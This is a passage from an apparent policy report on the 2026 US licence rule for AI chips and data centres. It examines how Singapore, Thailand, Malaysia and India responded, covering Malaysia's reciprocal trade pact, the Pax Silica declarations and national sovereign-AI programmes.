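A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for one large use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. This exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and is reported to BIS.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Thai media reported in late November that Washington had not yet given cloud companies clear guidance on how to apply.

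The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The department may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and it may blacklist the companies and people involved. Under import restrictions, a country could lose trade unrelated to chips because of what a private data centre did.

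To show that it does not tolerate evasion through remote access, a host government would need to see private data centres' customer records and have staff who can interpret them.

### How the affected countries responded

Before most governments had to respond, Nvidia told server makers not to deliver AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the rule, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. It was unclear whether the pause was temporary. For now, buyers in those four countries may be losing more supply because of Nvidia's caution than because of licence refusals by BIS.

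Singapore declined to enforce the American rule. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He said the government would still act against businesses that used Singapore to get around such controls or broke its own laws, and could facilitate US checks on companies there (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Singapore had already facilitated a check in June 2025, when American officials inspected chips at Megaspeed. Sweden and Switzerland took a similar position in the Cold War.

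Wong also disputed the impression that Singapore is full of Nvidia chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1% of the chips, because most chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Wong expected to manage the loss of some of that trade and worried more about supply for local companies. The same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department, and they agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore. Singapore is thus using its record of cooperation to try to negotiate terms that were imposed on it.

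**Thailand** has also promised to cooperate. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government would scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them. Kirida also wanted talks with Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming", and warned that new projects without US approval might not be finished. The Bank of Thailand expects the US curbs to have a limited effect on the country, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

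SiS, a large Thai distributor, says that before the rule existed it had refused orders and rental requests worth between one billion and ten billion baht after finding that the real user or its parent was linked to China. American brands make up half of its sales, so it had more to lose from US penalties than from a lost order. Thailand has only just begun to allocate electricity to new data centres, and an officer of the Thai data centre association told Taiwan's Central News Agency that operators could still change their mix of customers to fit the rule (聯合新聞網's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局*). This would have been much harder for operators that had already signed Chinese customers.

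Malaysia's trade minister likewise told data centres to comply.

Indonesia and Brazil appear less often in the public record of diversion. The C4ADS routes did not pass through either country, and BIS listed no address in either for Megaspeed or the six companies blacklisted with it. Nvidia's reported pause covers Indonesia but not Brazil, and the rule also threatens large data centre investments in Indonesia. Because neither country has much known smuggling to suppress, the practical test for both governments will be whether they let American officials inspect data centres and customer records.

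All of these governments could point out to Washington that it has itself approved large sales of AI chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* puts Alibaba's share at 75,000 chips. Even if all of those were Nvidia H200s, which do about as much arithmetic as an H100, Alibaba could have received 100 times the computing power that a Thai data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without needing a licence for more chips.

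Few of the approved chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. American officials can also argue that licensed sales, unlike smuggled chips, come with conditions.

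Prime Minister Wong could not have cited the total, because the committee published it two days after he spoke, and Kirida's reported remarks do not mention it. Dutch politicians have already made the same complaint about chipmaking machines. Southeast Asian governments that are asking Washington for licences have more reason not to complain, at least until they learn how many licences they will get.

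## Malaysia: a trade pact signed under tariff threat, its collapse and what followed

Malaysia faced more kinds of American terms than any other country covered by the November 2026 licence rule. In 18 months it received warnings about Huawei, signed a trade pact under threat of tariffs, and then came under a licence requirement it had no part in writing. Its wealth and its ties with the two leading states changed little in that time, so changes in its behaviour are easier to trace to the terms.

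### A Huawei announcement and a permit rule

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. BIS had warned less than a week earlier that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as proof that China was already exporting its own AI technology. Teo's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry then described the project as a private venture by a Malaysian company, Skyvast.

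The government gave up very little by withdrawing its endorsement, since 3,000 Ascend chips would have provided less computing power than 3,000 H100s. Skyvast could also still have installed the chips without it.

In July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit to export, tranship or move US-origin high-performance AI chips through Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* dates the requirement to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's version of the same report, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), correctly gives July 2025.

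Malaysia's permit covered only chips that were leaving the country or passing through it. A company could still import chips without telling MITI and rent them to Chinese customers once they were running. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* therefore went too far in concluding that the permit effectively made Malaysia an extension of US export controls.

The timing suggests that the government was also thinking about tariffs. On 7 July, a week before the permit rule, American officials had told MITI that the tariff on Malaysian goods might rise from 24% to 25%, and the two governments were still negotiating.

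### What Malaysia signed

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Johari Abdul Ghani, who became trade minister that December, later told parliament that it was not a conventional trade agreement but a unilateral arrangement that began with the American tariff, according to Newswav's *Govt conducts cost-benefit review of reciprocal trade pact with US*. In this report's terms, it was an agreement under threat, although bargaining changed parts of it. Malaysia, for example, kept some import duties on American goods, while Cambodia had to abolish all of its duties on them.

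The pact gave Malaysia modest tariff relief. The United States had already lowered its rate to 19% in August, and the pact kept it there. It also exempted 1,711 types of product, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. In return, Malaysia opened its market further to American companies, promised not to ban rare earth exports to the United States and pledged $240 billion in investments and purchases.

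Malaysia also accepted obligations on economic security. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) gives the full text. A week after the signing, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) published an explanation, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

| Article | What Malaysia agreed to | How the ministry explained it |
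|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | When notified, match American import restrictions on other countries, to address a "shared" economic or security concern | The two governments talk first, and Malaysia acts only if the concern is shared |
| 5.2, first paragraph | Align with all of America's own export controls, and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them | The two governments cooperate on sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law |
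| 5.2, second paragraph | Cooperate towards restricting dealings with people and companies on American blacklists | No separate explanation |
| 5.3 | Let the United States end the pact and restore its tariff if Malaysia signs a trade deal that endangers essential American interests | Consultations come first, and ending the pact would be a last resort |

The ministry had a reasonable case on Article 5.1, because the article refers to a shared concern and a government that denied sharing it could have argued that it need not act. The ministry's claim that discussions had to come first is weaker, because the text obliges Malaysia to adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" once it receives notice, or to agree on a timetable for doing so.

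The ministry's account of Article 5.2 left out the most important words. Malaysia promised to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", which goes much further than cooperation. Malaysian companies were also not to "backfill" the controls by selling buyers what American companies may not. The article lets Malaysia carry out these duties through its own regulatory process, so Malaysian officials would have decided how to align, but they would still have been required to do so.

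It is also unclear whether "in force" meant the controls that existed on the day of signing, which Malaysia knew, or whatever controls the United States had at any given time. The second reading would make this a substantial commitment, because Malaysia was promising to follow rules that Washington had not yet written, including the one it issued in November 2026.

The United States promised no chips in exchange. Under Article 5.2 it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls. The lack of a promise hardly mattered to Malaysian data centres in October 2025, because they could buy advanced chips without an American licence.

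### The argument over sovereignty

Domestic critics attacked the pact as lopsided and rushed. They argued that Article 5.1 would make Malaysia side with the United States against other countries, and that Article 6.2, which limits subsidies to state-owned companies, could undermine policies favouring the Malay majority and other indigenous groups. The opposition complained that the government had left it out of the negotiations, according to Malay Mail's *New Miti minister vows to tighten ART provisions during ratification talks* (2026). Santiago (2025), in *No blank cheques*, welcomed the new minister's willingness to renegotiate but wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any move to ratify.

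Article 5.1 covers tariffs, quotas and other import restrictions, though some critics called it a duty to support American sanctions. The sanctions lists appear in the second paragraph of Article 5.2, which has softer wording. The critics would have had a stronger case if they had cited the first paragraph of Article 5.2, which left much less room for interpretation.

The government also argued that Malaysia could always leave the pact. The Vibes' *Attorney-General’s Chambers* (2025) reports that the Chambers pointed to Article 7.5, which lets either side end it on 180 days' notice without the other's consent. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a right to leave protects a state only if it can bear the consequences of leaving. MITI was telling the public at the same time that Malaysian exports would face tariffs of 24% or more without the pact.

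Johari sounded more like the critics than the ministry he had taken over. In January 2026 he told parliament he would clarify loose clauses before ratification and nobody would be allowed to buy Malaysia's sovereignty for a 19% tariff rate. Anwar wanted written assurances from the United States.

The United States was also slow to ratify the agreement. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, had said domestic procedures would follow "in the coming weeks". In February Johari said it had not yet done so because it was too busy getting other South-East Asian countries to sign similar deals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries* (2026). His ministry's cost-benefit study would take another six to twelve months.

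### "Null and void"

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorise most of the tariffs Trump had imposed in 2025, including the one on Malaysia. Johari responded cautiously the next day, noting that Malaysia had signed the pact but not ratified it, and that the United States had other legal ways to impose tariffs (MITI's *Malaysia Safeguards National Interests Following U.S. Court Decision* (2026)).

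Three weeks later, on 15 March, he told reporters more bluntly that the pact was "null and void" rather than on hold, because the court had ruled that the United States could not impose blanket tariffs without giving reasons (Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026)). The ministry withdrew the statement the next day, and on 17 March his office confirmed it again. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* observed that Malaysia would be the first country to walk away from a trade deal with the Trump administration if the decision stood.

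American officials did not accept that Malaysia had withdrawn from the pact. One told The Diplomat that Anwar's office had sent no notice of withdrawal and that Washington fully expected Malaysia to keep its commitments (*Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal*, 2026). Johari said that he had no written notice from the Americans either.

The pact is signed but not in force, and Malaysia can abandon it by never ratifying it. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree. They have not exchanged these notifications. In July Johari told parliament that he would consult its members before deciding on ratification, which would make no sense if the pact no longer existed. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* still described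 the pact as unratified in late November. Neither government is publicly known to have given notice of termination.

Under the customary law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. Johari's March statement came close to making that clear, but the retraction and his later remarks have made Malaysia's intention less certain.

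The court ruled only on what an American president may do under one American law, so it did not void the pact. Fulcrum's analysis finds it debatable whether the whole agreement collapsed, since the security articles never depended on that law. But the 19% tariff limit in the White House's *Tariff Schedule of Malaysia* (2025) applies to the additional duty under a particular executive order of April 2025, which imposed the tariffs that the court struck down. If Malaysia ratified the original text today, it would promise to align with American export controls in exchange for a ceiling on a tariff that no longer exists.

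### The tariff threat returns

The tariff threat soon returned. The United States first imposed a temporary 10% tariff on its trading partners, then replaced it on 24 July with tariffs on 60 economies that it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Malaysia got a rate of 10% instead of 12.5% because it had committed in the trade pact to ban such goods, as Malay Mail's *Miti* (2026) explains. Malaysian exporters thus benefited from the pact even though the country's own minister had declared it void.

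On 25 November the US trade negotiator proposed further tariffs on 14 economies for producing more than their markets could absorb. Malaysia faces up to 18%, or up to 25% if Washington is dissatisfied with the current consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the pact. The existing 10% tariff would count towards these figures in some way, but Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) notes that the official notices don't explain how. The new tariff would be 8% if 18% is the limit for both tariffs together, but the total would be 28% if the full 18% is added to the existing tariff.

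Johari now invoked the pact himself. "You promised us a 19 percent tariff rate", he said of the Americans, insisting that all their tariffs together must stay below that figure (Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*). The pact's text gives him little support, because the 19% limit covers only the tariff that the court struck down, and Article 7.4 allows either side to add tariffs against unfair trade practices. His claim still makes sense as a bargaining position, because Malaysia signed early and wants something in return.

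Both governments have used the pact when it suited them. Johari called it void after the tariff behind it fell, and appealed to it when a new tariff approached. American officials credit Malaysia for promises it has not ratified, but they do not treat the 19% limit on their own tariffs as ruling out higher rates.

Malaysia also had less reason to hurry, because its exports were doing well without the pact. Trade with the United States rose 39.6% to RM378.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026). The economist Geoffrey Williams still considers the government short-sighted. He thinks Malaysia had secured favourable terms and weakened its position by retreating from them.

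### Telling data centres to comply

The government was much more obliging on chips. Johari announced a disclosure law for data centres on 12 November, four days before the United States issued its licence rule and during the scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed. Operators would have to report where their data centres are, who runs them, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The government had approved 117 data centre projects by then, and 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

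After the American rule came out, Johari told operators to follow it or stay out of Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Malaysia thus went further than Singapore, which had declined to enforce the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also said on 25 November, "We will comply".

MITI also promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that Washington had just blacklisted. It disputed only how many of them were Malaysian, putting the number at two rather than the three in the American listing.

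One of those companies is Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate it. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company bought chips for its own data centres. But by 18 November Malaysia was investigating, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Later that month Johari referred questions about a police inquiry to the home minister. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

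His account of smuggling in general shifted too. On 12 November he said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later he said he had yet to see documents showing that any tenant had done this, and that the government could not simply accuse people. He may have meant that he believed the reports but could not prove them.

On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and he asked the United States for a list of the companies buying them (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Customs officials would use the list to record the chips and check whether anyone later shipped them elsewhere.

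The cost of the American rule to Malaysia looks bearable. The bank CIMB expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-East Asia, but even its worst case cuts economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is roughly RM4 billion in an economy of about RM2 trillion. In that scenario, data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

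The loss would fall on an industry the government badly wants. Data centres and cloud services made up RM123.5 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total. CIMB's estimate covers losses under the rule. The damage would be greater than that if the United States cut Malaysia off from advanced chips altogether.

### Why chip compliance outlasted the pact

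Malaysia now tells its companies to do much of what Article 5.2 would have required, although no treaty obliges it to. Within a month of the court's ruling, it stopped treating the pact as binding, or even as still in existence. But it kept the permit requirement it had adopted in July 2025, during the tariff talks. If the permit had been only a concession to get lower tariffs, the government could have dropped it when those tariffs fell.

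The most likely explanation is that the chips come in a continuing series of deliveries. A supplier can stop the next delivery immediately, as Nvidia did in November, and no court ruling about tariffs would restart it. The trade pact's main reward was relief from a tariff penalty, so when that penalty lapsed, Malaysia had nothing left to gain by keeping its side. The pact's security articles had no separate reward, because the United States had not promised any chips.

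The comparison is imperfect because the two commitments placed different demands on the government. A government can easily keep a permit requirement that it rarely enforces, and the ministers who cited the requirement in November mentioned no prosecutions under it. Most of the burden of the promise "We will comply" also falls on data centre operators and their Chinese customers. Ratification would have bound the government itself, on subjects from halal certificates to state-owned companies. Malaysia may have found the less demanding commitment easier to keep, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

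The two threats were also not fully separate by late 2026. The licence rule included a warning of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and the new tariff proposal came nine days later. A Malaysian minister who wanted a lower tariff therefore had good reason to sound helpful about chips. The months between February and November are better evidence, because Malaysia kept its permit requirement while the tariff threat was much weaker. However, nobody outside the government knows how strictly it applied the requirement in that period.

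Malaysia has also kept some room to hedge between American and Chinese chips. Its disclosure law would cover only chips subject to American export controls, so a data centre running on Huawei's chips would not have to declare them. Johari has reassured operators that "other chips are fine".

### Unwilling or unable?

The government lacked information about the chips in the country and who used them. Its permit rule applied when chips left the country, so nobody had to report them on arrival. A customs form for a server doesn't necessarily show which chips are inside. MITI had no details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many operators only provide the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses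 a tenant's machines.

Some of the information that the new law would collect, such as electricity use, won't help much. Just Security's figure for a 100-megawatt data centre is 35,000 Blackwell chips. At that rate, the roughly 330 chips that reach the American limit on serving Chinese companies would draw about one megawatt, or 1% of the site's electricity, which is too little to identify from a power bill. A count of imported chips would be more useful against smuggling if officials could also inspect the sites and check serial numbers, but Johari has not said whether they will do so.

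A lack of capacity does not explain everything, however. The government had announced its permit rule 16 months before Johari admitted that the government did not know who the importers were. It had also approved all 117 data centre projects, and could have asked each applicant what hardware it and its tenants planned to install. Asking would have taken little effort, but it might have put off investors.

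Speedmatrix is a closer test. Between 12 and 18 November, the government went from having no plans to investigate the company to investigating it, although Malaysia's laws and customs service had not changed. The American rule came out during those six days and probably made the government more willing to investigate, though new evidence may have turned up or the police may have acted without the trade minister. The government may not be able to find anything. American investigators have far better access to Nvidia's records, and they have still not shown publicly that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

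The request for a list of buyers fits either explanation. A government that preferred not to know the names would be unlikely to ask for them in front of parliament, but asking also shifts responsibility to Washington. The Americans should soon have most of the names for new shipments, because the November rule requires exporters to apply for licences or file reports. Chips that arrived earlier are harder to trace. Nvidia could not account for all of Megaspeed's chips, so an American list of past buyers would also have gaps.

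Malaysia's own data will come late. The government expects to put its data centre bill to parliament in 2027, but data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the American limit need a licence by 17 February. Until the bill passes, MITI depends on information that operators volunteer and Washington shares. If MITI gets the list and still opens no cases, it will have much less reason to blame a lack of information.

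## India and the Pax Silica group: joining the supply chain while building alternatives

India has signed a much lighter agreement than Malaysia, whose trade pact contained many obligations and no promise of chips. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members promise to cooperate but make no specific commitments. India also funds its own computing power and AI models to depend less on foreign suppliers.

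### What the signatories agreed to

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", in Washington on 12 December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full declaration, which covers every stage of AI production, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The signatories "encourage" partnerships at these stages and "intend" to cooperate on investment security. They also recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, and will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to that technology.

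The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. It has no quantities, deadlines or inspections, and it doesn't define a trusted partner or name China. The closest it comes to a restriction is a statement that signatories seek to use only networks and data centres free from the control of "entities of concern". A government that ran its ministries on Huawei chips would have trouble reconciling that with the text, but the declaration gives nobody the power to penalise it.

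| When | Who signed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States |
| January to May 2026 | Qatar, the UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines, Norway |
| June 2026 | The EU, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, Kazakhstan |
| July 2026 | Italy |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, which matches this list without the EU. The Netherlands attended the launch and takes part in the group but has not signed.

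Two more texts followed. In June, 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November, the United States, India and eight others signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. It describes the technologies and infrastructure the signatories want to protect but adds no duty to supply anything. The State Department has proposed five working groups to follow it up. The declaration uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, with a footnote explaining that some participants take this to mean "artificial intelligence".

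American officials may want Pax Silica membership to carry obligations that its texts do not contain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries, which Reuters reported in August. The draft treats signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, it would add a condition that no signatory had accepted, much as BIS did when it reinterpreted its old rules on renting chips.

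### What membership has brought

Members have so far received more plans than goods. The United States has proposed a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported in early December that the financing was still unclear. The State Department also started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

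The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone under the Pax Silica name. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. If the Philippine account is right, a fairly weak member could reject an American demand and remain in the group.

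Membership doesn't seem to improve a country's export terms. Singapore, a founding signatory, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS announced that chips going to Singapore would need a licence. SK hynix still faces permit delays, although South Korea was also a founding signatory. The UAE got much better terms six months after it signed, but BIS justified them mainly by the war with Iran. India is not on the November licence list, which ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* gives in full, but neither are most countries that have never joined the group. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reasonably concludes that the test is whether partners' access to chips and other hardware changes.

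### American packages for foreign buyers

The American AI Exports Program offers more specific help. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it, and the department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of American companies assemble packages of chips, servers, data systems, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the program excludes Chinese companies and technology.

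The department received 78 applications and chose 33 groups on 16 November 2026. American diplomats will now offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the groups' packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, lists benefits including faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

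No foreign buyer appears to have bought a package through the AI exports programme yet. Selection brings government support but not a contract (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*). The large deals, such as those with G42 and Humain, have come from separate negotiations and ordinary export licences. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

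India illustrates that problem. American cloud companies already run several groups of data centres there and are building more. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that an official channel would add little in such a market and might slow business down. Indian buyers might also conclude that they need Washington's approval for purchases they can now make freely.

Chavez's larger criticism is that the administration offers control only over how a country uses its AI systems. A buyer could configure the systems and set rules for them, but it would have no guarantee that the supply of chips and models will continue, and no right to keep operating if American policy changes. Pax Silica could in principle offer a member more protection, but only if the member makes something the others need, which would make it harder to cut off.

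### India's way into the group

India objected to its place in the middle tier of the January 2025 chip rule, and in trade talks that spring its negotiators reportedly asked for the same treatment on technology exports as Britain, Australia and Japan. The rule's caps would have mattered more to India than to Poland, because India was already planning to put tens of thousands of chips into a public programme. Like Poland, India avoided the caps without giving anything in return.

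Relations worsened over the summer, when American tariffs on Indian goods reached 50%, partly to penalize India for buying Russian oil. India was absent from the launch of Pax Silica in December. Bhandari (2026) reports in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced only in January that India would be invited. The United States was therefore at least partly responsible for the delay, although Tran describes India as a state that delays commitments to keep its options open.

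In early February the two governments published the outline of an interim trade deal, which lowered the tariff to 18%. They said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including the graphics processors that data centres use, and would cooperate on export controls. They did not specify a number of chips or attach security conditions to the chips. Like Malaysia, India agreed partly under threat, but it promised only to cooperate on export controls, whereas Malaysia had promised to align with every American one. India's larger market probably helped it get the looser terms.

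Bhandari notes that India's terms were stricter than other countries' in one respect. India and the United States said they "will" establish rules of origin, while other American deals only reserve the right to do so. These rules determine how much of a product must come from India to qualify for the lower tariff. They could stop Chinese goods from getting the Indian rate by passing through India, but they don't govern what an Indian data centre may buy or whom it may serve.

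India signed the Pax Silica declaration in New Delhi on 20 February, along with a bilateral statement called the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership (Gulf Today, *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described India's entry as another sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year.

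The US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on the same day. Malaysia's trade minister soon called his country's pact void, but India stayed in Pax Silica and signed the second declaration in November. India had no reason to leave, since membership places almost no burden on it, so its staying doesn't show that voluntary terms last longer than terms signed under threat.

India can offer the group electrical equipment and, if it builds faster, far more computing power. Its companies are among the world's ten largest suppliers of some of the electrical equipment that big data centres need, according to Bhandari. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and ranked India fifth. Finishing such projects a year sooner would move India up to second, ahead of the United States. But the American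 company Colt took six years from buying the land to start operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai, while the first phase of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, though larger, was running in thirteen months.

### Subsidised chips and domestic models

The Indian government approved its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, ten months before the United States announced the caps, so the caps cannot have prompted it. The government contracts with private data centre companies and pays part of the bill when Indian start-ups and researchers rent their chips. By the government's count, the scheme had more than 38,000 chips by the end of 2025, at an average price of under a dollar an hour. Many are weaker than Nvidia's H100, but if all of them had been H100s that arrived after the caps began, they would have used up about three-quarters of India's three-year allowance.

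The programme also has a national dataset collection, AIKosha, and funds Indian-language models by developers such as BharatGen and Sarvam AI. Sarvam received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that by December 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 100,000 GB200s, which are newer and much faster Nvidia chips. A developer with Sarvam's resources can make a useful model for Indian languages, but not a frontier model.

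India's computing power comes almost entirely from American-designed chips, which Bhandari identifies as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own AI processors. Indian firms might well prefer cheaper Chinese hardware to Indian equipment, but Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare. Bhandari expects India to exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chain for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States.

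Chavez calls India's position "hybrid sovereignty" because the government controls data, the allocation of computing time and some models but relies on underlying American technology. That seems right, and it means India is hedging even as its industry becomes more closely tied to America's. The relationship doesn't amount to strategic integration like the UAE's. India is not publicly known to have promised, as G42 did, to drop Chinese suppliers, so it has very little to breach. Its dependence on American hardware comes from ordinary purchases, most of which would have happened without Pax Silica.

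India's hedge gives it time and some bargaining power, but not independence. If the United States stopped selling chips to India, Indian developers would keep the chips and models they already have, but both would soon be out of date.

### Did American terms cause the rush to build?

Many other governments have started similar projects. Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. Most build national models or secure computing power at home. Chavez attributes much of the enthusiasm to governments' fear that the United States will change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence against them.

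The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. The first count came out in November 2024, before the caps, and the second after a year that included the caps, their withdrawal and several rounds of tariffs. That year also brought cheap, capable Chinese open-weight models and an enormous rise in AI investment worldwide. Any of these could have persuaded a government to start a project. Chavez's list of motives includes keeping sensitive data under national law, developing local industry and preserving national languages, and governments would still have these motives if US policy were perfectly predictable.

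Newly worried countries can account for only part of the growth. At the 2024 average of 1.3 projects per country, 20 more countries would have added about 27 projects, but the total rose by about 90. Much of the rest probably came from governments that already had a project and started more.

Comparing the tiers would be a better test. If the caps drove the rise, projects should have multiplied faster in the countries that faced them than in the 18 exempt partners. Chavez has not published that breakdown, but said the underlying data would appear in a CNAS index later in 2026. The known cases don't fit the theory especially well, since South Korea and Japan were exempt from the caps and have two of the more ambitious programmes. But both faced American tariffs, so other imposed terms may have influenced their programmes.

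The count also gives a small language model the same weight as a national computing centre, and researchers may simply have become better at finding projects. Not every project reduces dependence on the United States. A government that spends its budget on Nvidia chips for a national data centre gains control over how it uses them, but it also becomes more committed to Nvidia as a supplier.

### Import the best models or build lesser ones?

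In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that most governments that try to build frontier models are wasting their money. He thinks governments should want the best models available, because companies with weaker AI may lose to foreign competitors and states with weaker AI may fail to stop attackers with better systems. But only the United States and China have the capital, energy, chips and talent to make those models, and the most ambitious projects elsewhere aim to match what America had a year earlier.

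In Leicht's view a failing national project is more dangerous than none at all, because it fails slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on a national developer will want to give it another year, and may push businesses and public offices to use its inferior products. Leicht would rather see governments negotiate long-term supply agreements with foreign developers, and separates three risks that these should cover:

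- **Rising prices.** A supplier raises its rates or offers a worse product once customers depend on it. Buyers can protect themselves by keeping the ability to switch developers.
- **Restricted supply.** A supplier short of computing power diverts it to more important uses, much as oil exporters hold back production. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, as does having some at home.
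- **A complete cut-off.** No affordable measure removes this risk. A state can run its most sensitive systems in its own secure data centres, and share a fallback developer such as Mistral with close allies.

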